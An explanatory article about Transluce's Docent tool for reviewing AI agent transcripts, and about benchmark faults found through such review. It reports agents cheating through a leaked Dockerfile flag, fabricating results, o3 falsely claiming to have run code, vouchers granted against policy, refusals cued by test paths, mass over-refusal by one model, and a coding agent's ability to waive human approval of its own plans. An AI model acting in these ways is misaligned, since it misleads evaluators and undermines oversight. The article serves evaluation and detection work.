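# Transluce's Docent and the case for systematically reviewing AI agent runs

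## What can a benchmark score hide, and how does Docent help people look?

Docent is a tool that uses language models to search, summarize and compare the records of what AI agents did during tests. The nonprofit lab Transluce released a first version in March 2025 and has since rebuilt much of it. Docent is made for transcript review, in which testers look at how an AI system went about its tasks as well as counting how many it passed.

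An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. For example, an agent might have to find a link in a text file on a computer, download the program it leads to, run it and report the secret text it produces. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that carry its commands to the machine and bring back the results. The files, software and network access on that machine are the environment. One attempt at the task is a run, and the record of every message, command and output in it is the transcript. A benchmark collects many such tasks and scores them automatically. Its headline number is usually the solve rate, the share of runs marked correct.

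Now suppose the agent finds the file, reads the link and types the right download command, but the command fails because the tester's machine has no internet connection. The agent tries a few other things and gives up. The solve rate counts this run the same as one in which the agent never found the file. This happened in InterCode, a benchmark of beginners' hacking puzzles, and Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) use it in *Introducing Docent* to show what a score leaves out. Once they turned on internet access, the agent solved the task reliably.

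Kevin Meng and Vincent Huang wrote that piece with Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, and Transluce published it on March 24, 2025, with a public preview of the tool. The lab had launched in October 2024 with Steinhardt as co-founder and chief executive, according to *Jacob STEINHARDT*, a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI. In an opening letter, Transluce's founders wrote that tools for understanding AI must be scalable and open. By scalable, they meant training AI agents to do much of the work. They wanted the tools to be open because they thought the public should help decide how to judge whether a model is safe to release.

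### The argument of March 2025

According to Meng and colleagues, testers run evaluations to draw general conclusions about how an agent behaves, and often about how close variants would behave, such as the same model with a better prompt or one more tool. A solve rate measures only how often one particular combination of model and scaffold passed.

Some of the remaining failures occurred because the task was too hard for the model. Others are near misses like the download puzzle, where a small change to the prompt or the environment would have turned failure into success. Still others come from tasks that nobody could pass, because the answer key is wrong or the question makes no sense. Meng and colleagues point to two earlier discoveries of this kind. Vendrow and colleagues had found 120 badly written questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school-level math problems. Those questions had obscured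 differences between the leading models, because when the best models get nearly everything right, faulty questions account for a good part of their remaining errors. The second discovery involved SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects. OpenAI researchers found that incorrect tests and broken environments were causing the benchmark to reject many correct solutions. OpenAI paid software engineers to screen out the ambiguous and unsolvable problems, and the cleaned set, SWE-bench Verified, took months to make.

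Even months of paid screening may not have been enough to remove the flawed tests from SWE-bench Verified. *The Benchmark You Crammed For* (Bob, 2026), a blog post, reports second-hand that OpenAI has since found flawed tests in 59.4% of the benchmark's hard problems.

Successes can mislead as well. An agent may have memorized part of the solution, or it may find a shortcut, a way of passing the task without doing what the task was meant to test. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent passed a security exercise by reading the answer from a setup file left in the environment. An impossible task lowers every agent's score by the same amount, so it can leave their ranking unchanged. A shortcut can change the ranking because it helps only the agents that find it, and more capable agents may be better at finding shortcuts. Testers therefore can't assume that the effects of impossible tasks and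 shortcuts cancel out.

Scores also miss behavior that nobody thought to measure. Meng and colleagues found an agent that got stuck on a puzzle and started to produce gibberish. The score for that run correctly shows that the agent failed, but it doesn't show the strange behavior.

The transcripts contain all of this, but they take a long time to read. A benchmark of 100 tasks with 10 runs each produces 1,000 transcripts, and Meng and colleagues put the total at millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even at 5,000 tokens per transcript, reading them all would take about 250 hours, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Many transcripts are far longer, and a single one can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a short overview that accompanied the release. At 200,000 tokens each, the 1,000 transcripts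 would take one person five working years to read.

A tester could instead read a small sample of the transcripts, which works for common problems but does badly for rare ones. If agents cheat in 10 of the 1,000 runs, a person who reads 20 transcripts at random has about an 82% chance of seeing no cheating. The US standards agency NIST, which has no stake in Docent, also warns evaluators that reading everything by hand can take prohibitively long and that spot-checks may miss infrequent behavior such as cheating. NIST adds that evaluators should review transcripts again whenever they test a new model, since it might find new ways to cheat. Benchmark designers can fix the faults they know about in advance, but they can't easily screen for a shortcut that no agent has yet taken, so careful design doesn't remove the need to review transcripts.

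Meng and colleagues also complained that few tools existed for testing an explanation for a failure after reading the run. Someone who suspects that a missing program caused it has to install the program, run the agent again, wait, and then work out what else changed between the two attempts.

### What the first version did

The 2025 version of Docent had four functions, the simplest of which was summarization. For each transcript, a language model wrote a short account of the main steps and picked out moments where the agent made a mistake, did something unexpected or made real progress. If the benchmark came with a correct solution, Docent summarized that too. Clicking on part of the summary opened the matching place in the transcript. In a chat window beside the transcript, users could ask questions of a model that had access to both the transcript and the solution.

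A user typed a description in ordinary language, and a language model searched all the transcripts for passages that fit. The description could be narrow (cases where the agent needed the internet and couldn't reach it) or very broad (did the agent do anything irrelevant to the task?). A keyword search couldn't have found the gibberish that the broad question turned up, because nobody could have guessed which words it would contain.

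A search over hundreds of runs may return hundreds of hits, so the next function, clustering, sorted them into groups. Docent first extracted a short description of how each transcript matched the query. A large language model proposed categories from these descriptions, and a smaller model assigned each description to a category. Docent then adjusted the result so that the categories overlapped as little as possible and together covered everything. Using a smaller model for the assignments presumably saved money, because the categories have to be proposed only once but every description has to be assigned. A user could also cluster in stages. On InterCode, the Transluce team first grouped the reasons the agent got stuck, saw that missing software was a common one, and then grouped those cases by the missing program.

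Intervention let users test the suspicions raised by those three functions. An agent that is forty steps into a task has created files and changed settings, and copying its conversation onto a fresh machine would not restore them. Docent therefore saved snapshots of the agent's virtual machine during the run. A user could go back to a snapshot, change one thing (add a hint, rewrite a line of the agent's code, delete a sentence from a tool's output) and let the agent carry on from there. If the agent now succeeded where it had failed, the change was probably the reason, but a single new attempt can also turn out differently by luck, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Repeating both versions several times gives much better evidence.

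Docent relied on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, to run and record the tests. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that Docent's summaries often reported problems that were not there. They planned to add automatic checks and expected that AI investigators would one day choose and run the interventions themselves.

### From searches to rubrics

Free search finds examples well but doesn't count them reliably. If the query is "where does the agent cheat?", one reader would include an agent that looks up the published fix for the bug it is supposed to repair, while another would call that ordinary research. A language model that decides what counts as cheating separately for each of 1,000 transcripts may count this behavior in some and not in others, and then the total means little. Schwettmann discussed this problem in a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*,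 noting that even humans find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

Transluce responded by turning the query into a rubric, a written description of the behavior to look for. An AI reviewer, which Docent calls a judge, is a language model that reads each transcript and reports whether it matches the rubric. Transluce's user guide, *Search and clustering*, treats every search query as a rubric, however short. The lab then added an assistant to help people write better rubrics.

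Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* describes this process. The user typed a rough description of what to find, such as cases where the agent keeps calling a program that isn't there. The assistant sampled some transcripts from the collection and drafted a rubric with a step-by-step procedure for deciding whether a run matched. It explained how it had understood the request and asked the user how to handle borderline cases. The user replied in plain language and the assistant revised the rubric, and they repeated this until both the wording and the intention were clear. Users who had already labeled transcripts by hand could supply the labels, and the assistant would propose changes wherever the rubric gave a different result. Transluce took this care because AI reviewers take rubrics literally and apply them inconsistently, often interpreting a phrase in a way its author never meant.

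With a settled rubric, Docent could label every run "match" or "no match", and the user could count the matches. Transluce's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*, the product page from this period, suggests plotting the number of reward hacks (cases where a model earns its score by exploiting the scoring) over a model's training, or comparing two models. It also tells users to spot-check individual matches before drawing charts. A precise rubric makes the labels more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

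### Analysis plans

By 2026 many developers were handing this kind of work to coding agents, which write and run programs on request. Transluce's *Docent Agent*, from May 2026, describes a command that let people ask about a whole collection of runs from inside coding agents such as Claude Code or Cursor. The command returned a report that cited the runs behind each claim.

But coding agents also make mistakes, and Transluce's post *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 17, 2026) gives these as the reason for another redesign. A coding agent may misread the data format, make an unfounded assumption, or pick out a few striking examples and build a misleading story on them. The finished report looks the same with or without such errors. For example, a script that treats runs with no recorded score as failures will still draw a tidy chart. The evidence of the error is in hundreds of lines of the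 agent's logs, which few people will read. Transluce had built Docent because nobody could read all the transcripts of the agents under test, and now the agent doing the analysis also produced a long transcript.

An analysis plan is a short program, shown on a web page so that a person can check each step. It has two kinds of step. A query step selects, groups or combines data using a restricted form of SQL, the standard language for databases. It doesn't use a language model, and the same query on the same data always gives the same table. A reading step sends each row of that table separately to a language model with a set of instructions, and collects the answers.

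Transluce demonstrated Docent by searching for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that measures how many recent code changes from GitHub an agent can reproduce. A user asked Claude Code to score runs for possible cheating, and Claude Code wrote the plan. Its query step selects the first 200 runs, by identification number, that the benchmark marked as solved. Its reading step gives the full text of each run to the model GPT-5.5, with a rubric that defines suspicious behavior and a fixed format for the reply. When the plan's script runs, Docent uploads and displays the plan, and the 200 calls to GPT-5.5 start only after approval. Transluce reports that it found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

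A reader of the plan in this example can see small choices that affect what the result means. Taking "the first 200" runs amounts to random sampling, because Docent assigns random identifiers and sorting by them shuffles the runs. The sample would be biased if the identifiers followed the order of the tasks. The restriction to solved runs matters more. It suits the question of how much of a benchmark score to believe, but it would be wrong for measuring how often agents try to cheat, because it excludes runs in which an agent cheated and still failed. Someone who saw only the final percentage could easily take it for the answer to either question.

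Plans can be longer than this. In an example from Transluce's technical guide, *Analysis Plans*, a query selects 100 transcripts and a reading step summarizes the agent's mistakes in each, using 100 model calls. A second query gathers the summaries into a single row, and a final reading step sorts them into five to ten categories in one call. Together, these general-purpose steps do what the old clustering function did. Docent stores the result of every step, so a user who changes the end of a plan doesn't have to rerun the beginning.

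The plan's author also controls what the reading model sees. By default, according to Transluce's fuller documentation, the model receives all the messages in a run but none of the attached data, such as the score. The author can add selected fields or cut a long transcript down to, say, its last five messages. The author can also require the model to cite specific passages in its explanation. A person who doubts a verdict can then click through to the cited passage and read it in about a minute, while reading the whole transcript might take hours.

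Reviewing a plan before it runs can reveal a bad sample or a vague rubric, but someone still has to follow the citations afterwards to catch transcripts the model misread. Not every step requires human approval, either. Query steps run without it. For reading steps, users can turn on automatic approval in their account settings, and a script can include an instruction that overrides the account setting in either direction. Since the coding agent writes the script, it can waive the check on its own work. A team that relies on human approval would benefit from checking scripts for that instruction.

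### What is open source, and what became of intervention

In March 2025 Meng and colleagues said they were working on open-sourcing the Docent interface. The code later became public, and in April 2026 Transluce's *Self-host Docent* explained how to copy the repository from GitHub and run the server and interface on one's own machines. By July, Transluce's *Self-hosting* had replaced those instructions with a notice that self-hosting is "not a generally supported path today". The lab now directs most people to the version on its website and asks organizations with sensitive data to contact it.

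Public code is open source only if it has a license that lets other people use and change it. In late July 2026, Transluce's GitHub page listed the main Docent repository as public but showed no license next to it. The repository may still have one, because such listings can miss a license stored in a subfolder. The plugins that connect Docent to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex carry the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The package for sending data to Docent from Python does too, according to DepScope's *docent-python*, a listing from April 2026. Anyone can therefore build on the plugins and the package, but a company that wants to adapt the server should check its terms first.

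Docent seems to have lost its intervention feature quite early. In August 2025, five months after the launch, Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* described a tool to "summarize, cluster, and search over agent transcripts", with no mention of resuming a run. The June 2026 edition describes a platform for analyzing records after an evaluation has finished, and both kinds of step in an analysis plan work on existing data. This doesn't prove that Transluce removed the function, but new users can't count on finding it.

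In 2025, Docent users could edit a failed run to test what had caused the failure. Without that feature, one of the analyses Transluce now recommends is to compare a model's failed runs with another model's successful runs on the same tasks, and ask a language model whether avoiding the failure made the difference. The language model's judgment is weaker evidence than such a test. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to come up with a difference whether or not a valid one exists, so these comparisons can suggest hypotheses but not validate them. To test a hypothesis, users will generally have to change the environment or the prompt themselves and run the agent again.

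## What did Transluce find in the first four benchmarks?

In the March 2025 writeup, Meng and colleagues applied Docent to transcripts from four benchmarks. They found missing software and faulty tasks in InterCode, a leaked answer in a copy of Cybench, customer-service agents giving away vouchers in τ-bench, and a file path in AgentHarm that revealed the purpose of the test. They examined InterCode by far the most thoroughly. The agents ran on GPT-4o and versions of Claude that newer models have long since replaced, so the examples are now mainly useful for illustrating the method.

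### InterCode: from 68.6% to 78%

In each InterCode puzzle, the agent must find and submit a hidden piece of text called a flag. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on each of 79 puzzles, and it succeeded in 68.6% of the 395 runs. Many of the failures involved missing programs, so the team installed eight system tools and six Python packages for jobs such as reading image metadata and inspecting network traffic. They also turned on network access. With these changes, the solve rate rose to 78%.

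The 37 extra successes are unlikely to be due to luck. With 395 runs on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 percentage points, and the gain was 9.4 points.

The team made all the changes together, so it's harder to say which one produced the gain. Meng and colleagues credit it to "simply adding those packages", but network access alone could have let the agent solve puzzles such as the one with the failed download. Some of the new packages are also useless without a connection, such as whois, which looks up the registered owner of an internet address by querying a server. A third set of runs, with the network on and no new packages, would have separated the two effects.

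With an internet connection, the agent could also look up solutions, since the puzzles come from picoCTF, a public practice site, and people have posted solutions online. Meng and colleagues link to one of these but don't report checking whether the agent looked any up.

Another team's experiment suggests that the packages may have contributed only part of the gain. Three months before Docent came out, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues described a much stronger InterCode agent in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). It solved 81 of 85 tasks within five attempts, and 78 without the extra packages. The drop was only 3.5 percentage points, but a stronger agent may be better at working around a missing program.

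### The eleven tasks that still failed

After the fixes, 11 tasks were still unsolved in five runs. Meng and colleagues reviewed them by hand, judged four to be broken, and used interventions to try to get successful runs on the other seven.

| Task | Why the runs failed | What the team found or tried |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Error in the answer key | The agent had found the right flag |
| 59 | Answer key out of date | No correct lookup could pass |
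| 55 | Scaffold couldn't show an image | Solved with the image's characters typed out |
| 56 | Scaffold couldn't show an image | Judged broken |
| 47 | Agent misread the number format | Solved after a hint about encodings |
| 69 | Agent missed a step in the algebra | Solved after a prompt to rewrite the formula |
| 70 | Agent couldn't open a disk image, then ignored a suspicious file | Solved after hints about both |
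| 71 | Agent ignored a file named "hidden" | Solved after a reminder to look at it |
| 79 | Agent's code relied on variables that no longer existed | Solved after three edits to the code |
| 85 | Long PowerShell script to reverse engineer | Unsolved |
| 86 | Vigenère cipher, which encrypts with a repeating keyword | Unsolved despite several hints |

Task 59 asks who owns a particular IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. According to a solution posted in 2023, the answer was Wilhelm Zwalina. The address has since changed owner, so an agent that does the lookup correctly gets a different name and fails. An agent can pass only if it has memorized the old answer or finds it somewhere else. Other benchmarks also go out of date. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome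 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use.

Tasks 55 and 56 are broken in a weaker sense, because GPT-4o could read images but this scaffold couldn't show it any. A tester who wants to know how well the agent handles text puzzles can reasonably drop the two tasks, but one who wants to know what GPT-4o can do should fix the scaffold and keep them.

The agent failed all 20 runs on the four broken tasks. It succeeded in 308 of the other 375 runs, or about 82%. Of the 87 failures in total, 20 were on broken tasks and 35 were on the seven tasks that the agent never solved unaided. The remaining 32, more than a third, were on tasks that it solved in other runs.

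Even the 82% figure corrects only for undeserved failures. The team looked for faults among the tasks that always failed, but didn't report a similar search for undeserved successes, which InterCode probably had. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes submitted flags belonging to unrelated tasks. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two and may have been easy, but Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the models' training data probably included part of the benchmark.

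They had also already excluded three of the four broken tasks (55, 56 and 59) and corrected the answer to the other (15). Their agreement makes Transluce's diagnoses more credible, but it also means the faults were public before Docent existed. Transluce's team identified the broken tasks by hand, so this part of the writeup is weak evidence that Docent could have found them by itself.

### What a successful hint proves

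In Task 47, the agent must turn a list of numbers in a Java program into text. Java treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so 063 means 51, the code for the character "3". The agent read it as 63, the code for a question mark. When the team encouraged it to consider other encodings, it read the numbers correctly and solved the task.

In Task 69, the agent must recover a message, written as a number M, that has been encrypted with RSA. The encryption raises M to the power e, divides the result by N and keeps the remainder C. The agent knows e, N and C. By the definition of a remainder, M^e = C + kN for some whole number k. The agent also knows from the task description that M^e is not much larger than N, so k must be small. It can therefore try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until C + kN has an exact e-th root, which is M. GPT-4o never wrote the equation down by itself, but it did so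 and solved the task once the team prompted it to rewrite the formula.

Some of the other interventions gave the agent more help. In task 70 the flag was in slack space, the unused area after the end of a file on a disk, and the team had to search the web to learn this before they could hint at it. In task 79 they rewrote the agent's code three times, until it no longer relied on variables persisting from one step to the next.

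In each case, someone who had seen where the agent went wrong chose the hint. A success after such a hint shows that the agent could do the remaining work once it was past the obstacle, but doesn't measure what it can do unaided. That helps predict what a slightly better agent could do, and there is evidence that the prediction was right for two tasks. Turtayev and colleagues' agent solved tasks 69 and 79 without human hints when a stronger model, o1-preview, did the planning for GPT-4o.

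The baseline for these comparisons is also weak. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and might succeed on the sixth attempt with or without a hint. For each rescued task, Meng and colleagues link to one successful run. The octal example is still convincing because the transcript shows the exact mistake and its correction.

Failures can also have several causes. In task 70, the team first had the agent use a tool that helped it open the disk image, but the solve rate didn't improve. The agent succeeded only after it also got the hint about slack space. A tester who stopped after the first change might have concluded that the tool made no difference. *AgentCheck* (2026), which presents a newer tool for altering the responses an agent gets from its tools, acknowledges that this tool introduces one fault at a time and that the tests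 didn't cover failures with several causes.

### Did InterCode's maintainers adopt the fixes?

InterCode's current maintainers have mostly not adopted Transluce's changes. Transluce ran a version of InterCode adapted for Inspect, and the current version belongs to Inspect Evals, a public collection of such adaptations (usually called ports). According to Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, the maintainers leave out 22 tasks that need the internet, including the download puzzle, where Transluce had switched the network on. Only one of the 14 packages Transluce added, pycryptodome, is now on the default list, though users can add the others through a setting.

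None of the four broken tasks is on the list of exclusions. If they are all still impossible, an honest agent can solve at most 74 of the 78 remaining tasks, or 94.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.6% in February 2026, which is 73 tasks. It may have been one task short of that maximum, or it may have passed some of the four by other means and failed more of the solvable ones. The transcripts of its five failures could show which happened.

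### The leaked answer in Cybench

Cybench is a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, much harder than InterCode's. Zhang et al. (2025) reported in *Cybench* that, without step-by-step guidance, the agents they tested solved only tasks that human teams had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest task took a human team almost 25 hours.

Meng and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times on each task. It succeeded in 25% of the 200 runs and solved 12 tasks at least once. When they asked Docent to look for unintended shortcuts, it immediately found one in a task called Chunky. The agent was supposed to attack a blogging service by cache poisoning, which means tricking the service into storing a harmful page and serving it to other visitors. Instead, it opened the service's Dockerfile, which lists the instructions for building the environment, and found the flag there.

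The transcript alone shows that this success was undeserved. To find out whether Claude could solve the task properly, the team deleted the flag from the recorded output and had Claude continue from that point. It failed in all ten tries.

Ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate up to about 26%, because an agent with a 26% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. That range includes the agent's 25% average over the whole benchmark. The result therefore rules out Claude solving Chunky reliably from that point, but not solving it occasionally. It is also weak evidence about fresh attempts, because each of the ten continued from a run in which the agent had already looked in the Dockerfile.

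After corresponding with Zhang and colleagues, Meng and colleagues reported that the main Cybench repository had never contained the exposed flag, which makes the finding less damaging to Cybench. Someone accidentally included the flag when adapting the benchmark for Inspect in November 2024, and the maintainers fixed the error in February 2025. Transluce had copied the code in January, so it tested an outdated version. The fix came before Docent's release, but anyone who used the Inspect port between November and February may have recorded the same false success.

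The leak would have been hard to spot from scores. Chunky accounts for 5 of the 200 runs, so it could have raised the solve rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Inspect Evals checks new ports. Contributors compare their results with the published ones and investigate differences of more than 5%, so they could easily miss an error of this size. They also review logs by hand for broken tools and signs of cheating. But to save money they often test only 10 to 20% of a benchmark, and a random sample of that size would miss any one faulty task at least 80% of the time.

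Inspect Evals' *Cybench* now includes reference solutions that users can run to confirm that tasks are solvable. These help detect impossible tasks but not leaked flags, because a reference solution still works when the flag is also in an accessible file.

### Vouchers in τ-bench

In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer while following a written company policy. Meng and colleagues searched the airline portion and found two cases in which Claude gave a customer a $100 voucher against the rules. The policy allowed compensation only if the customer both complained and asked for it. In one case, the customer's wife had died, and Claude offered the voucher unprompted as a gesture of condolence.

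The condolence voucher is a clear violation, since the customer hadn't asked for anything. Meng and colleagues don't describe the other case, and the compensation policy is hard to judge agents by. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines a task in which a customer complains about a delayed flight and the answer key expects a $50 voucher. Read literally, the policy offers that voucher only to customers who also want to change or cancel their reservation, so an agent that follows the text and refuses would fail the task. *PolicyBank* (2026) identifies the same clause as a fault affecting three tasks. An AI reviewer that checks vouchers against the written policy could therefore report a violation where the agent did what the benchmark's designers wanted.

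Two cases also don't give a rate, because Meng and colleagues don't say how many runs they searched. The search missed much larger problems with τ-bench itself. Princeton's page on the 50 original airline tasks, *Benchmark*, reports known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of them. A companion page, also titled *Benchmark*, covers the other 26, and the faults it lists include answer keys that call for vouchers the policy forbids. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later reported that benchmark examples had leaked into one τ-bench scaffold. The Transluce team had been looking for surprising behavior, and that kind of search can miss a wrong answer key, because an agent that fails because of one may have behaved normally.

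*τ²-Bench* (2025), the benchmark's successor, has a stricter policy, under which agents may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks and the reason is listed. That clearly excludes condolence vouchers, but the policy keeps the disputed condition about changing or cancelling a delayed reservation.

### The file path in AgentHarm

AgentHarm tests whether agents will help with harmful requests. Docent found runs in which the agent tried to open files that didn't exist, which suggested a mistake in the task setup. The error message included the missing file's path, which began with "benchmark/harmful_tools/". In one run, Claude saw this message and refused to plagiarize a short story. Meng and colleagues shortened the path to "tools/" in the transcript and resumed the run, and Claude no longer refused.

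If the path caused the refusal, the benchmark makes Claude look safer than it would be in ordinary use, where file names don't normally indicate that a request is harmful. But the evidence comes from one transcript, and Transluce doesn't report how many attempts it made with or without that path.

The edit also removed two clues at once. The word "benchmark" suggests a test, and "harmful" suggests that the request is wrong. A model that refuses because it has noticed a test may behave differently when it believes nobody is checking, while one that refuses because the tools were labeled harmful has only responded to a warning. Running the agent several times with each of "benchmark/tools/" and "harmful_tools/" would help to tell these explanations apart. Measuring how much the error message affected AgentHarm's overall refusal rate would take many more runs, since the message could matter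 only in runs where the agent looked for a missing file.

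## Who reviews agent runs this way now, and what have they found?

The largest published use of Docent outside Transluce is in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an October 2025 paper from a Princeton-based project led by Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl. Their team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, producing 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000, and used Docent to review 2,184 of the transcripts. The team thanks Transluce's Steinhardt and Meng for feedback, but it wrote the rubrics and checked the results itself.

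The transcripts came from four benchmarks. AssistantBench consists of practical questions that take several web searches to answer, SciCode tests whether agents can write scientific programs, and CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce the results of research papers by running the papers' code. The fourth was the airline part of τ-bench, where Docent exposed the leaked test examples. The scaffold, from the benchmark's official repository, gives the model a file of worked examples, some of which were tasks from the test itself. The team discarded the scores from these runs, which had cost about $1,000, leaving 1,634 transcripts for the main analysis. Kapoor and colleagues believe they would have missed the error without transcript review. Comparing the example file with the test before the runs would also have caught it, but apparently nobody made that comparison.

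The discarded runs still showed some behavior that a score wouldn't capture. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A benchmark gives that run a zero, the same score as a run in which the agent declines to book anything.

### What the rubrics matched

For each benchmark, the team wrote rubrics for six kinds of behavior: breaking an instruction, misusing tools, recovering from a mistake, checking an answer, running into an obstacle in the environment, and taking a shortcut. GPT-5 read every transcript, including some of its own, because it was also one of the models under test.

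| Share of failed / successful runs that matched | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction | 67% / 45% | 11% / 0% | 63% / 28% |
| Misused a tool | 32% / 25% | 98% / 100% | 90% / 84% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 56% / 2% | 44% / 28% | 40% / 11% |

The rates depend heavily on how the team worded each rubric. On SciCode, a single tool error anywhere in the run counted as misuse, and nearly every run had one. On AssistantBench, the agent had to fail at the same action at least twice in a row without changing its approach for a run to count.

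The obstacles included crashed browsers, missing files and packages that wouldn't load. Kapoor and colleagues report that they affected roughly 40% of failed tasks overall, which suggests that the missing software in InterCode was not unusual. But an obstacle in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure. On SciCode, 28% of successful runs also met one (the team counted a run as successful if it solved any part of the task). The gap between 56% and 2% on AssistantBench is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rubric matched only runs that ended without a final answer, and those were very unlikely to succeed.

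Kapoor and colleagues would have needed interventions like those in Docent's first version to find out which obstacles mattered, but they say replaying so many runs was beyond their computing budget.

Agents broke an instruction in over 60% of failed tasks on both AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, but the mistakes differed. On CORE-Bench, agents filled in the final report incorrectly, for example by writing text where the form required a number. An agent could reproduce a paper's result and still fail this way. On AssistantBench, agents gave answers without finding all the evidence for them, such as naming the nearest bar as wheelchair accessible without checking. They made the same mistake in 45% of successful AssistantBench runs, so many of the correct answers were partly guesses.

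AssistantBench instructed agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 followed this so strictly that it sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information, which lowered its accuracy. Other agents tried to decline as the scaffold instructed, but the benchmark counted their explanations as answers.

The team also reports eight AssistantBench cases in which an agent came across the answer to its task online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. It describes three of them, and in two the agent saw the answer but didn't use it, so not all eight were cheating. Some of the CORE-Bench shortcuts are clearer cases of cheating. For example, when DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a paper's script to run, it wrote invented numbers into the file. The team gives examples of such shortcuts but no overall rate.

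People checked a sample of GPT-5's matches and confirmed 87% of 49 for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on τ-bench, and all 31 for answer-checking on CORE-Bench. That is reassuring for those three rubrics, but the team published no such check for obstacles or shortcuts, or for any SciCode rubric. The 40% figure for obstacles therefore depends on GPT-5's unconfirmed judgment. The team didn't measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts in which GPT-5 had found no matches.

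Agents that checked their work succeeded more often. On SciCode, agents succeeded in 50% of runs where they wrote a test and passed it, and in 27% of the rest. On CORE-Bench the gap was smaller, with success rates of 30% and 26.5%. These are correlations, and checking may not explain them. An agent can pass its own test only if at least some of its code already works, so the SciCode comparison partly reflects which runs were going well. Stronger models may also check their work more often.

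### Transluce's later studies

In April 2025, a month after Docent's release, Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often told users it had run code when it had no tool for doing so, and it defended the claim when they questioned it. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would miss this, because a model can give a correct answer and still make up how it got there.

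A later study compared two OpenAI coding models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex when both used the same scaffold. According to Transluce's summary in *Transluce*, a recruitment page from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. The prompt never mentioned a time limit. Transluce concludes that timeouts caused the lower score.

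That is plausible, because the newer model timed out in an extra 20% of its runs, and timeouts would explain the whole gap if about a third of those runs would otherwise have succeeded. But some may have been slow because the agent was stuck, in which case more time wouldn't have helped. Transluce also told Docent to look at tasks on which the newer model had done worse. Any two models will differ on some tasks by luck, and this selection leaves out the tasks where working longer may have helped. Rerunning both models with a longer limit, or telling them about the limit, would test the explanation directly.

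### Who else uses Docent?

Little public evidence is available about other users. Transluce's documentation mentions people who use Docent to look for oddities in long reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out an answer) and to watch for unwanted behavior during training, but it doesn't name them or report what they found.

Citations are a poor guide to adoption, since researchers also cite tools they haven't used. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how well AI reviewers detect benchmark faults, discusses Docent among earlier work. It also describes two benchmarks that have their own AI reviewers. In PostTrainBench, where agents train language models, the reviewer reads the agents' code and data. It reported 23 cases of misused test data across five agents. In PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers, the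 reviewer searches the transcripts for forbidden web addresses. Both benchmarks use their reviewers to disqualify runs for known kinds of violation, while Docent's users often start without knowing what they will find.

### What government testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own hacking tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 private tasks ten times. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarizes the results, and a longer case study gives the details without naming the models. Staff first read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks, then used what they noticed to decide what to count across the whole set.

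The most serious problem involved a model labeled B4. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically typed this apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks the model had never tried.

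AISI noticed the refusals in a chart of transcript lengths, without needing a language model. A keyword search then turned up usage-policy warnings in 31% of the transcripts from B5, the same developer's newest model. B5 had solved 55% of the tasks at least once, which may understate its ability.

AISI used a language model to look for agents that gave up, because agents can word this in many different ways. On ten tasks that no model solved, three models spent 20 to 60% of their messages saying that the task was impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. The AI reviewer read the messages one at a time, without the commands the agent had run, and AISI accepted its labels without checking them. Docent's reviewers normally see the whole transcript, so they can check a claim against what the agent did.

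The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old transcripts for cheating. It counts a run as cheating if the agent solves the task in a way that undermines what the task was meant to measure. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from December 2025, explains the method. Staff wrote a rubric for each benchmark listing the known ways to cheat, with examples of what to include and exclude. Three language models then read each transcript with its score and the intended solution, and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI counted the cases that averaged at least 5, and people confirmed every successful cheat it reported.

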